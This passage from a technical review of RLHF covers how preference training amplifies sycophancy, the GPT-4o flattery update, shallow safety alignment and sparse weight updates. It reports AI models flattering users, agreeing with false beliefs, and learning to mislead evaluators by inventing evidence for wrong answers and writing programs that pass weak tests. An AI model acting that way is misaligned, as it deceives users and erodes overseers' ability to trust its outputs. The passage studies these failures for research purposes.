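When the KL penalty is very strong, 1/β is close to zero and the optimal policy is close to the reference model. As 1/β increases from zero, the share of answers with the feature initially grows at a rate equal to the feature's covariance with the learned reward among the reference model's answers. If a share $p$ of those answers has the feature, and their average reward is $\Delta$ higher than that of the rest, the covariance is $p(1-p)\Delta$.

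For example, suppose 30% of answers flatter the user and these score 0.4 higher on average than the rest. The covariance between flattery and score is 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.084, so the share of flattering answers initially rises at 8.4 percentage points per unit of 1/β. If they score 0.4 lower, the share initially falls at the same rate.

Developers use much weaker penalties, for which the first-order rate is a poor approximation. Training multiplies the odds of the feature by exactly $m_1/m_0$, where $m_1$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over answers with the feature and $m_0$ is the average over answers without it. The table shows the share of flattering answers at the optimum when the initial share is 30%.

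| Scores | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.3 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every flattering answer scores 0.4 more than every other answer | 39% | 49% | 62% | 96% |
| Every flattering answer scores 0.4 less | 22% | 16% | 10% | 0.8% |
| Flattering answers score 1; 1% of the others score 3 and the rest 0 | 49% | 39% | 5% | under 0.1% |

In the last row, flattering answers score far higher on average, so weak optimisation favours them. Stronger optimisation favours the few excellent answers that do not flatter, and flattery almost disappears. Shapira and colleagues use a similar example to show that changing β can reverse the effect on flattery.

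They also point out that a model that almost never shows a feature is largely protected from amplification, because $p(1-p)$ is close to zero. Strong optimisation removes this protection. If 1% of answers flatter and each scores 0.4 more than the others, the optimal policy flatters 36% of the time when β = 0.1.

### From raters' choices to the reward

Shapira and colleagues relate the reward gap to raters' choices. They consider pairs in which one answer agrees with a user's false belief and the other corrects it. For each pair, they take the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer, then average over pairs. If raters follow the Bradley-Terry model and comparisons are unlimited, agreeing answers have a higher average reward than correcting ones exactly when the average log-odds are positive.

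Raters can prefer agreement in most comparisons even when its average reward gap over correction is negative. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, and the other 10% are so bad that they win only 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of comparisons, but the average log-odds is 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60 = −0.09. According to the first-order result, agreement should therefore become less common, but in this example that happens only when the penalty β is above about 10. At β = 1, training removes most of the very bad answers, and the share of agreeing answers rises from 30% to 37%. The sign of the average reward gap can therefore be misleading at the penalties that developers use.

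Human raters seem to favour agreement. According to Shapira and colleagues, a 2023 study of preference data by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models share this tendency, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's answer. For each question, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored them with three public reward models of 0.4 to 7 billion parameters. Agreeing answers had the higher average score on about 30–40% of prompts, with similar rates for all three reward models. The researchers used different instructions to generate the two sets, so differences in style, such as a more encouraging tone, may account for part of the gap.

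The sign of the gap did predict the effect of best-of-N sampling. Choosing from more samples made the selected answer agree with the user's mistake more often on prompts where agreement scored higher, and less often on the others. This is a good test of the mechanism because the researchers measured the gap on answers from a different model.

The evidence from PPO is weaker. A public PPO checkpoint was more sycophantic than its supervised starting point across the full set of prompts, but it was not trained against the reward models that were measured. Those models scored correction above agreement on most prompts, so the overall rise in sycophancy needs an explanation. The score gaps may have been larger on prompts where agreement scored higher, the checkpoint's own reward may have differed, or the checkpoint may have learned to agree on some prompts and then done so on others.

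Shapira and colleagues assume unlimited comparisons and exact optimisation. They derive the smallest change to the policy that would stop training from increasing agreement, which is equivalent to subtracting $\beta\log(m_1/m_0)$ from the reward of each agreeing answer. This penalty is 0.4 in the first row of the table. Applying it requires a reliable detector of agreement with false beliefs, which the policy might learn to evade. They did not test the penalty in training.

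### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

According to OpenAI, quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, adding a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes, weakened the influence of the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that offline evaluations missed the problem and that some testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because results in trials with users were favourable.

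This explanation fits the covariance account well. Covariances add, so a combined reward amplifies flattery when the weighted sum of the gaps is positive. A moderate change in the weights can therefore reverse the result, even if neither reward changes. Suppose the main reward scores every flattering answer 0.3 lower than the others and the user-feedback reward scores it 0.5 higher. The combined gap is positive when user feedback has more than 37.5% of the weight. If 30% of answers are flattering before training and β = 0.1, giving user feedback 25% of the weight reduces that share to 14%, while giving it 50% raises the share to 54%.

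Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answer, because that person may share the mistake in the prompt. Users who give thumbs-up ratings are judging answers to their own prompts. The OpenAI case is consistent with the theory, but OpenAI has not published an experiment that isolates the effect of the new reward.

### Sycophancy before preference training

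Models can be sycophantic before any preference training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open model families on three benchmarks after each stage of training. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points in those four. OLMo 3 7B was the only model that became more sycophantic on all three benchmarks after preference training.

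| Sycophancy of OLMo 3 7B | Pretrained | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer under pushback | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Agrees with the user's stated opinion | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Flatters or avoids challenging the user in giving advice | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |

Even here, supervised fine-tuning accounts for most of the rise in flattering advice. The largest increase after fine-tuning was in agreement with opinions, and it came after a further stage of training with verifiable rewards.

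Yang and colleagues' results are strong evidence that preference data need not be the main cause. But all three families used DPO or a related offline method, so the results do not show what PPO would do with a reward model fitted to human choices. The supervised data may also include answers from older chatbots already trained on preferences, in which case some of the sycophancy would still come indirectly from preference data.

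*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) explains part of the disagreement between earlier studies. Whether a suggestion changes a model's answer depends on both how strongly the model favoured that answer and how far the suggestion shifts the odds. For example, a suggestion that shifts the odds fourfold against an answer leaves it unchanged if the model favoured it by 8 to 1, but reverses it if the model favoured it by only 3 to 1. Post-trained models usually favour their answers more strongly, so they may change them less often even if users' suggestions shift the odds just as much.

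Across 13 checkpoints, Yao and colleagues found that every pretrained model already deferred to claims in the prompt, and deferred more to a professor than to an unreliable source. Pretrained models largely did not give way to a plain objection, but every post-trained model did, including those trained with supervised fine-tuning alone. Yang and colleagues found that pretrained models also often abandoned correct answers, but their test was very different. It used free-form answers and a series of escalating rebuttals, whereas Yao and colleagues read the probabilities of multiple-choice options after a single follow-up message.

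### More convincing wrong answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training a model with PPO makes its mistakes harder for people to spot. In one task, a seven-billion-parameter model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, a model of the same size wrote a program. The researchers had the correct answers to the questions and a full set of tests for the programs.

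Wen and colleagues trained the question-answering model with two alternative reward models. One had learned from people's judgements of answers and arguments for this kind of task, and the other from general preferences collected on Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare chatbots. For programs, the reward came from an automatic check of whether the program passed the two easiest tests. They chose this check because their evaluators typically wrote only two or three simple tests.

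Thirty-five people then judged the answers, with three minutes for each, and ten students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each. Correctness barely improved after PPO, but people approved of more answers and made more mistakes in judging them.

| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, Chatbot Arena reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval, percentage points | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
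| Evaluators' error rate before and after | 42.9%, 58.5% | 40.8%, 48.2% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that evaluators approved | 41.0%, 65.1% | 46.7%, 70.2% | up 18.3 points |

An error rate of 58.5% is worse than guessing, because there are only two possible answers. The figures for approved wrong answers cover only questions that both models got wrong, so the increase does not come from a change in which questions the model missed. The trained models invented or selected evidence for wrong answers, and wrote programs that passed the evaluators' tests but were harder to read.

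Three minutes is not enough to read 5,000 tokens carefully, so the size of the effect may depend on the time limit. Still, the experiment measured people's judgements, and an error confined to the reward model would not have made them approve more wrong answers.

### Retraining on the policy's own answers

The reward model can be retrained on comparisons of the policy's latest answers to correct scores that are too high. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) argue in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* that this can fail because the policy determines what the reward model learns from.

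Write θ for the policy's parameters and $\phi^*(\theta)$ for the reward model fitted to that policy's answers. If $J$ is the usual training objective, the full gradient is

$$\frac{d}{d\theta}J\big(\theta,\phi^*(\theta)\big) = \frac{\partial J}{\partial\theta} + \frac{\partial J}{\partial\phi}\,\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta}.$$

PPO and REINFORCE follow only the first term. The second term measures how changing the policy's answers would affect its future reward by changing the next reward model. For instance, if the policy produces an overrated answer, raters can mark it down, and the next reward model should then score such answers lower. The full gradient accounts for this drop in future reward, but ordinary training keeps reinforcing such answers because they currently score high.

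The exact second term is too expensive to compute for a large model. Gauthier and colleagues approximate it for a single answer, under a squared-error loss, by

$$-(\text{proxy score} - \text{true quality})\times\|\nabla_\phi r\|^2,$$

where the last factor measures how sensitive the score is to the reward model's parameters. Suppose that factor is 4 and the correction has a weight of 0.1. An answer with a score of 5 and a true quality of 2 then has a corrected score of 3.8, while one with a score of 3 and a true quality of 6 has a corrected score of 4.2. The better answer is now ahead.

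The first test used an artificial problem with ten dimensions and a known true reward. Ordinary repeated training approached the best solution and then drifted away, while training with the correction reached it. The drift was most likely when the reward model was too small to represent the true reward, and a larger reward model could greatly reduce it. So omitting the second term does the most harm when retraining cannot fix the reward model's errors.

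They then trained Llama-3.2-1B for 500 rounds with a frozen language model as the rater, updating only the last part of the reward model. On 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, another language model preferred the corrected policy to the ordinary one in 63% of non-tied comparisons. But the correction used the simulated rater's preferences to help choose each training answer, information that ordinary training lacked. A version that estimated the correction from successive reward models won 55%, with 374 ties. Its one-sided p-value was 0.029, so a two-sided test would narrowly miss the usual 5% threshold.

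A feature that raters actually like can also build up over repeated rounds, even with an accurate reward model. If each round's KL penalty is measured from the previous round's policy, the effects multiply. With a constant reward gap of 0.4 and β = 1, flattery would rise from 30% to 39% after one round and to 76% after five. Gauthier and colleagues did not measure length or flattery, so their experiments don't show how much each mechanism contributes to the drift in such features.

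### Raters, reward models and optimisation

A feature can become more common during training because raters prefer it, because the reward model exaggerates their preference, or because optimisation magnifies a small difference in reward. The evidence suggests that the cause varies by feature.

The bias toward length seems to come more from the reward model than from the raters. Singhal and colleagues found that the preferred answer was only slightly more likely to be the longer one, but the reward models' scores correlated with length at 0.55 to 0.72. Balancing the WebGPT comparisons by length removed the correlation but reduced the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, hardly better than chance. On RLCD, balancing left a correlation of 0.62, so unequal lengths in the data cannot be the only cause. A form of data augmentation roughly halved the WebGPT correlation without reducing accuracy,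 which suggests that reward models need not rely so heavily on length.

Wen and colleagues' results suggest that training amplifies persuasion because of how raters judge answers. Different people's judgements of the same programs had a correlation of 0.63. Their judgements correlated almost as strongly with the simple two-test reward (0.59) but only at 0.49 with true correctness, so the reward was a better model of human judgement than correctness was.

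Raters' preferences contribute to sycophancy, but Yang and colleagues' results show that supervised data can matter more. Shapira and colleagues' theory attributes the bias in the reward entirely to raters, but only because it assumes that the reward model has unlimited data. Their experiments did not compare the reward models' preferences with those of human raters on the same pairs. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stressful working conditions could also shift many raters' preferences at once, in which case agreement between raters would not reveal the bias. Nobody has yet tested this hypothesis on preference data.

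Best-of-N gives the clearest evidence that optimisation magnifies a difference, because the reward model stays fixed while N grows. For a fuller comparison, researchers could take pairs of answers that differ in only one feature and measure how often raters choose the answer with the feature, how often the reward model does, and how common the feature becomes after training. A large difference between the raters and the reward model would indicate overgeneralisation, and a large further rise in the trained policy's answers would indicate magnification.

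### Why nobody can predict the feature in advance

The covariance formula applies to any feature, but a researcher has to choose the feature before measuring it. Features also occur together, so if flattering answers tend to be longer and the reward model scores longer answers higher, training will increase flattery even though flattery itself doesn't affect the score. Penalising length may then reduce flattery, or it may shift the policy towards another feature that nobody has measured. The covariance also changes as training changes the policy, so a measurement on the starting model's answers may soon be out of date.

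Even a known reward does not determine what a real run will learn. Wen and colleagues' experiment rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests, which every fully correct program passes. So on any problem where the starting model writes some correct programs and some that fail those tests, the closed-form optimum must make correct programs more common. If 20% of programs were correct and 50% passed the two tests, strong optimisation would raise correctness to 40%. In the experiment, correctness barely rose. Perhaps the starting model wrote few correct programs for the problems on which it had room to improve, or perhaps PPO found it easier to learn shortcuts that worked across problems. The theory treats each prompt separately, so it cannot predict which shortcuts a network will carry over to new prompts.

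## How much of the model does the training change?

Safety training mainly alters the first few tokens of an answer, probably because a model rarely changes course once it has begun to refuse or comply. Reinforcement learning leaves most of a model's stored weights exactly as they were, partly because storing weights in 16 bits rounds away very small updates. Rounding alone does not explain why supervised fine-tuning usually changes far more weights than reinforcement learning does, or why it tends to make a model forget more.

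### Safety training and the first few tokens

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2025), Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found that safety training mostly changes a model's probabilities near the start of its answers. In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025), Bach, Nguyen and colleagues found the same pattern in Llama 3.1 8B. On harmful requests, the KL divergence between the safety-trained model and its base model fell from about 1.8 at the earliest tokens to about 0.5 at later ones. These figures also include the effects of all the other training that separates the two models.

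Researchers use the term *shallow alignment* for training that teaches a model only how to begin a refusal. If such a model starts to comply with a harmful request, it may not go back to refusing.

Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, derives the pattern from the policy gradient. Let $\mathrm{Harm}(y)$, between 0 and 1, be the harm in a finished answer, and let $h_t$ be the harm to expect after the first $t$ tokens if the policy writes the rest. The gradient of expected harm is a sum over positions:

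$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Harm}] = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Harm}(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y_t\mid y_{<t})\big].$$

Given the first $t$ tokens, the average of $\mathrm{Harm}(y)$ is $h_t$, so $h_t$ can replace it. The factor $\nabla\log\pi$, known as the score function, averages zero over the possible next tokens. Each term is therefore a covariance:

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Harm}] = \sum_t \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}}\big[\mathrm{Cov}\big(h_t,\ \nabla\log\pi(y_t\mid y_{<t})\big)\big].$$

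Suppose the first $k$ tokens determine whether an answer is harmful. After them, $h_t$ is the same whichever token comes next, so the covariance is zero and gives training no signal to change the later tokens. Young calls $k$ the *harm horizon*.

The closed-form optimum leads to the same conclusion. It multiplies each answer's reference probability by $e^{-\mathrm{Harm}/\beta}$. If all continuations of the same $k$ tokens are equally harmful, this factor is the same for each, so their relative probabilities stay as they were in the reference model.

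### Does it follow that training cannot go deeper?

Young concludes that standard objectives cannot produce deep alignment, "regardless of optimization quality". That follows only if the early tokens completely determine whether an answer is harmful, so that later tokens never change the outcome.

Suppose a reference model starts to comply in half of its answers to a harmful request, and each time it does, it has a small probability of switching to a refusal. An answer that switches counts as harmless. The table gives the size of the gradient on each of the two choices, whether to start complying and whether to switch, assuming each has its own logit. It also gives the optimal policy for β = 0.1.

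| Chance of turning back in the reference model | Gradient on the first choice | Gradient on turning back | Chance of turning back at the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.25 | 0 | 0% |
| 1% | 0.25 | 0.005 | 99.6% |
| 20% | 0.20 | 0.08 | 99.98% |

If the model before training never recovers from a bad start, Young's conclusion that shallow alignment is optimal holds exactly. If it recovers even 1% of the time, the optimal policy under a weak KL penalty almost always recovers, so shallow alignment is no longer optimal. Under a strong penalty (β = 1), the optimal policy recovers only 2.7% of the time, which would hide this effect. Young's estimate of how much each position changes at the optimum applies to strong penalties, but developers usually use weak ones.

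Training may still stop long before it reaches that optimum. In the 1% case, the gradient on turning back is 50 times smaller than that on the first choice. It shrinks further as the model learns to refuse immediately, because the model then rarely reaches the point where it could turn back. If training does stop early, shallow alignment is a sign of unfinished training, the explanation Young rejects.

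The theorem also assumes training on the policy's own answers. DPO on a fixed set of pairs pushes up every token of the preferred answer and pushes down every token of the rejected one, with the same weight at each position. The terms for later tokens don't vanish just because the early tokens have determined whether the answer is harmful.

In real networks, the same weights produce the tokens at every position, so changes driven by early tokens can also alter later ones. Young shows this in an appendix and predicts that these later changes will not make the model more likely to return to a refusal, but reports no experiments. Bach and colleagues' late KL of 0.5 is consistent with later tokens changing, but testing the prediction about refusals would require measuring how often the model returns to one.

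Young's remedy is to start the model from bad beginnings that the developer supplies and penalize it when it fails to steer back towards a safe answer. Beyond the harm horizon, optimal training with this penalty raises the log-odds of recovery by a fixed amount. For example, a penalty weight of 5 would raise a 1% chance of recovery to 60%. The penalty works because training no longer depends on the policy producing a bad beginning itself.

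### A model that continues what it has begun

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) attributes shallow alignment under supervised fine-tuning and DPO to the base model's tendency to continue an answer the way it began. If the base model can predict the rest of a refusal from its first words, training on the later words changes the model little.

Their formal assumption is that after some number of tokens, the base model gives the next token of each training answer a probability above $1-\varepsilon$. The gradient of the next-token probabilities at those positions is then less than

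$$C\sqrt{2\varepsilon},$$

where $C$ limits how strongly the logits respond to the parameters. With ε = 0.01, the bound is 0.14$C$. The result holds at the start of training, before the weights have moved.

To check the assumption, Lyu and colleagues used 256 harmful instructions, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. In both Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the average probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions and then levelled off at around 0.5, for both refusals and harmful answers. With ε = 0.5 the bound is $C$, but this gradient can never exceed $C/2$, so the bound excludes nothing.

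A direct calculation suggests a more moderate effect. In supervised fine-tuning, the gradient on the correct token's logit is one minus that token's probability. If the average probability rises from 0.1 at the start of an answer to 0.5 later, the average gradient falls from 0.9 to 0.5. The model would then learn more from the early tokens, but it would still learn from the later ones.

The two accounts are compatible because a strong tendency to continue makes turning back rare, so Young's covariance is small at later positions. But they differ on tokens that are hard to predict and do not affect harm, such as the reason given for a refusal. According to Lyu and colleagues, supervised fine-tuning should change those tokens, while Young's formula gives no reason to expect reinforcement learning to change them.

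Bach and colleagues argue for a more general cause: gradients weaken over the course of an answer, because early tokens influence everything after them while later ones depend on long chains of context. The falling KL fits all three explanations. A developer could distinguish them by rewarding a feature that depends only on the end of an answer, such as whether it closes with a question. The model should learn this slowly if position itself is the cause, but if Young is right, the change should appear at the end of the answer.

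### Most weights stay the same

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared the weights of public models before and after their last stage of training. It counted a weight as unchanged if it had moved by no more than $10^{-5}$.

| Algorithm | Model | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | Tülu 3 8B | 81.4% |
| DPO | Tülu 3 70B | 95.2% |
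| KTO | Eurus 7B | 96.0% |
| KTO | Llama 3 8B | 81.2% |
| SimPO | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 86.5% |
| ORPO | Mistral 7B | 76.9% |
| PPO | Mistral 7B, for mathematics | 80.8% |
| GRPO | DeepSeekMath 7B | 68.5% |
| GRPO | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 86.0% |
| PRIME | Eurus 2 7B | 77.0% |

KTO, SimPO and ORPO are methods similar to DPO that train on fixed data. The last four rows cover online training on mathematics and other reasoning, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained with verifiable rewards. None of the ten is a chat model trained with PPO against a learned model of human preferences, so the table does not directly cover the original form of RLHF.

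Supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% of weights unchanged. Reinforcement learning changed about the same share of entries in nearly every weight matrix, except in the normalisation layers, which hardly changed. The changes to each matrix had almost full rank, so they could not be described as movement in a few directions.

Mukherjee and colleagues then repeated two training runs from the beginning, updating only the weights that had changed the first time. The average test score rose from 40.3 to 41.9 for DPO, and from 69.8 to 72.2 for PRIME, an online method that also rewards intermediate steps. In the DPO run, 94.0% of the weights matched those from the full run, and in the PRIME run 90.5% did. All of the weights matched within $10^{-4}$, but this is a loose test, because a typical weight is only about 0.01 and training may have changed many weights by less than $10^{-4}$.

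The main explanation proposed for why reinforcement learning leaves most weights unchanged is that the model trains on answers it was already likely to give. Supervised fine-tuning on a model's own filtered answers left 91.2% of weights unchanged, while DPO on unfamiliar answers left only about 7% unchanged. A KL penalty made little difference, as GRPO left 69.8% of weights unchanged with it and 68.8% without it.

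### Changes too small to store

Part of the puzzle comes from how computers store the weights. The usual 16-bit format, bfloat16, keeps only about two to three significant decimal digits, so an update smaller than roughly 1/256 of a weight normally leaves the stored value unchanged.

Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, show how this interacts with Adam, the standard optimiser. Adam divides each weight's average gradient by its typical size, so each step is usually about as large as the learning rate, whatever the size of the gradient. They used a learning rate of $3\times10^{-6}$. For a weight of 0.02, the smallest visible change is about

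$$\frac{0.02}{256} \approx 7.8\times10^{-5},$$

and reaching it takes about 26 steps in the same direction.

| Weight | Smallest visible change | Steps needed in one direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.0000078 | 3 |
| 0.02 | 0.000078 | 26 |
| 0.2 | 0.00078 | 260 |

The fraction 1/256 is an approximate threshold. Near 0.02, neighbouring bfloat16 values are about 0.00012 apart, so a weight that starts exactly on one of them has to move half that distance, 0.00006, which takes about 20 steps in the same direction. If the steps go in random directions, covering 26 step-lengths takes about 26², or nearly 700, steps.

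Systems commonly keep a second, 32-bit copy of the weights, where small updates add up. The model computes with the rounded copy, so these updates don't affect its answers until they add up to enough to change a rounded weight.

Miahi and Belilovsky trained five models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on mathematics with verifiable rewards. At each step, about 99% of the weights had a non-zero gradient, but about 99% of the rounded weights stayed the same, so sparse updates do not imply sparse gradients. Between 94.8% and 97.6% of the weights were too large for a single typical step to change their rounded values.

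Zhu, Zhang and colleagues tested the explanation in *The Path Not Taken* (2025) by raising the learning rate in training with verifiable rewards, and most of the apparent sparsity disappeared. They also report that Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal removed most of it by storing the weights in 32 bits, which did not improve task performance.

Rounding also makes the result of retraining only the changed weights less surprising. The frozen weights had not visibly changed in the first run, so freezing them had little effect on the second.

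The measured share of unchanged weights also depends on how changes are counted. A fixed tolerance of $10^{-5}$ can miss large relative changes, such as a weight that doubles from $10^{-6}$ to $2\times10^{-6}$. Zhu and colleagues instead counted a weight as changed if its stored value differed. For DeepScaleR, a mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters, they found 53.8% of weights unchanged. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) used the fixed tolerance on the same model in *Sparsity Curse* and found 77.4% unchanged.

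### What rounding does not explain

Reinforcement learning still changes fewer weights than supervised fine-tuning under the stricter count. Zhu and colleagues found that 36% to 92% of weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% after supervised fine-tuning. In Klear-Reasoner-8B, the supervised stage left 0.6% of weights unchanged, and the reinforcement-learning stage that followed left 69.5% unchanged. Rounding affects both stages, so something else must make their updates differ.

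A lower learning rate is one likely cause. Miahi and Belilovsky note that reinforcement learning usually needs smaller steps than supervised fine-tuning, and their runs became unstable above about $5\times10^{-6}$. At $2\times10^{-5}$, a weight of 0.02 would need only four steps to change visibly. The public models differ in learning rate, number of steps and data, so comparing them cannot show how much each contributes.

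The gap between supervised training and reinforcement learning also varies across models. Wu and colleagues found one supervised mathematics model with 60.4% of its weights unchanged, and one trained with verifiable rewards with only 46.5% unchanged. Together with the 91.2% figure for supervised training on a model's own answers, these results suggest that the share of weights that change depends more on the size of the updates and the source of the answers than on whether the training is called reinforcement learning.

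Rounding also doesn't explain why so many weights are unchanged after a long run. Miahi and Belilovsky's figure of 99% describes a single step, whereas Mukherjee and colleagues compared the beginning of training with the end. DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for more than 8,000 steps. Over that many steps, even random changes of $3\times10^{-6}$ each would typically move a weight by about 89 times that amount, enough to change a weight of 0.02 after rounding. The model's updates must have been smaller than $3\times10^{-6}$ or cancelled one another more than random changes would.

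Zhu and colleagues attribute the pattern to the structure of the pretrained network. Each on-policy step keeps the new policy close to the old one, which limits how far the weights can move. Their theorems bound the size of the step and show that a small step preserves most of a weight matrix's structure. They also argue that the step avoids the directions to which the model's behaviour is most sensitive, but this does not follow from the theorems.

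They found that five models trained from the same starting point, using different data and algorithms, changed many of the same weights. In one layer's query matrix, for example, two runs both changed 58% of the weights that either changed, compared with 43% expected by chance. Mukherjee and colleagues found similar overlaps and suggest that a pretrained model contains a partly reusable subnetwork.

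Rounding could produce much of this overlap by itself, because small weights are more likely to change visibly in every run. Suppose that 20% of weights are small and each has a 90% chance of changing, while each of the rest has a 10% chance. Two independent runs would each change 26% of the weights, and 65% of those changed in one run would also change in the other, compared with 26% if every weight were equally likely to change.

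Zhu and colleagues rotated some of a model's weight matrices without altering what the model computes. Training then changed a different set of weights in those layers, and the overlap with the weights changed in an ordinary run fell to chance. The overlap therefore depends on how the network represents its computation. But a rotation also changes which individual weights are small, so this test does not separate the effect of sensitive directions from the effect of rounding either.

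Zhu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning rotated the main directions of the weight matrices much less than supervised fine-tuning did, including in a pair of 14-billion-parameter models with similar mathematics scores. Most of these results come from training with verifiable rewards, but two chat models trained with DPO and SimPO also showed little rotation, so the pattern extends to offline preference training.

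Two training runs can change the same weights in different ways. When Wu and colleagues compared pairs of models trained with verifiable rewards from the same starting point, the two sets of changes were almost perpendicular in nearly every layer. Averaging the weights of two such models reduced their accuracy, whereas averaging two supervised models improved it. If there is a reusable subnetwork, different runs evidently change its weights differently.

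### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may preserve a model's earlier abilities better because it changes fewer weights. This is doubtful, because storing the weights in 32 bits instead of 16 can greatly increase the number that change without improving performance on the task. A direct test would repeat the same run with 16-bit and 32-bit weights and compare how much the model forgets.

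In *RL's Razor* (2025), Shenfeld and colleagues trained language models and robot-control models on new tasks, using either online reinforcement learning with rewards for success or supervised fine-tuning, and then tested older abilities. At similar performance on the new task, the models trained with reinforcement learning had forgotten less. The change in a model's behaviour, measured by its KL divergence from the starting model on the new task, predicted how much it forgot. They argue that online reinforcement learning favours solutions close to the starting model, while supervised fine-tuning moves the model towards whatever the demonstrations contain.

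A simple case shows why the source of the answers matters. Let $p$ be the starting model's probability of a correct answer. For any policy that is always correct,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \log\frac{1}{p} + \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\text{ given a correct answer}).$$

If the starting model answers a prompt correctly with probability $p$, and training makes it always answer correctly, the KL divergence of the trained policy from the starting model is at least $\log(1/p)$. The policy reaches this minimum by dropping the wrong answers and keeping the correct ones in their original proportions. For example, if the starting model gives one correct answer 40% of the time, another 10% of the time, and wrong answers otherwise, the policy with the smallest KL gives the two correct answers 80% and 20% of the time, and its KL is $\log 2$.

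| Policy after training, always correct | KL from the starting model (nats) |
|---|---|
| Both correct answers, in their original proportions | 0.69 |
| Only the more common correct answer | 0.92 |
| Only the rarer correct answer | 2.30 |

All three policies solve the task equally well. Reinforcement learning without a KL penalty tends to end between the first two rows, because the policy gradient favours the more common of two equally rewarded answers. Supervised fine-tuning ends in the third row if the demonstrations use the rarer answer.

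This calculation explains the difference in KL but not the forgetting. A policy could stay close to the starting model on the new task's prompts and still change greatly on others, so the link between KL and forgetting depends on how the network generalises. The argument also implies that supervised fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers should cause less forgetting than fine-tuning on answers from another source.

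Xu and colleagues' PPO runs without a KL penalty showed that training online with a learned reward does not by itself keep the policy close to the starting model. InstructGPT's lower scores on some public benchmarks show that RLHF can cause forgetting too. The evidence that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting comes mostly from tasks with a clear measure of success, where training pushes the policy less to keep changing once it succeeds.
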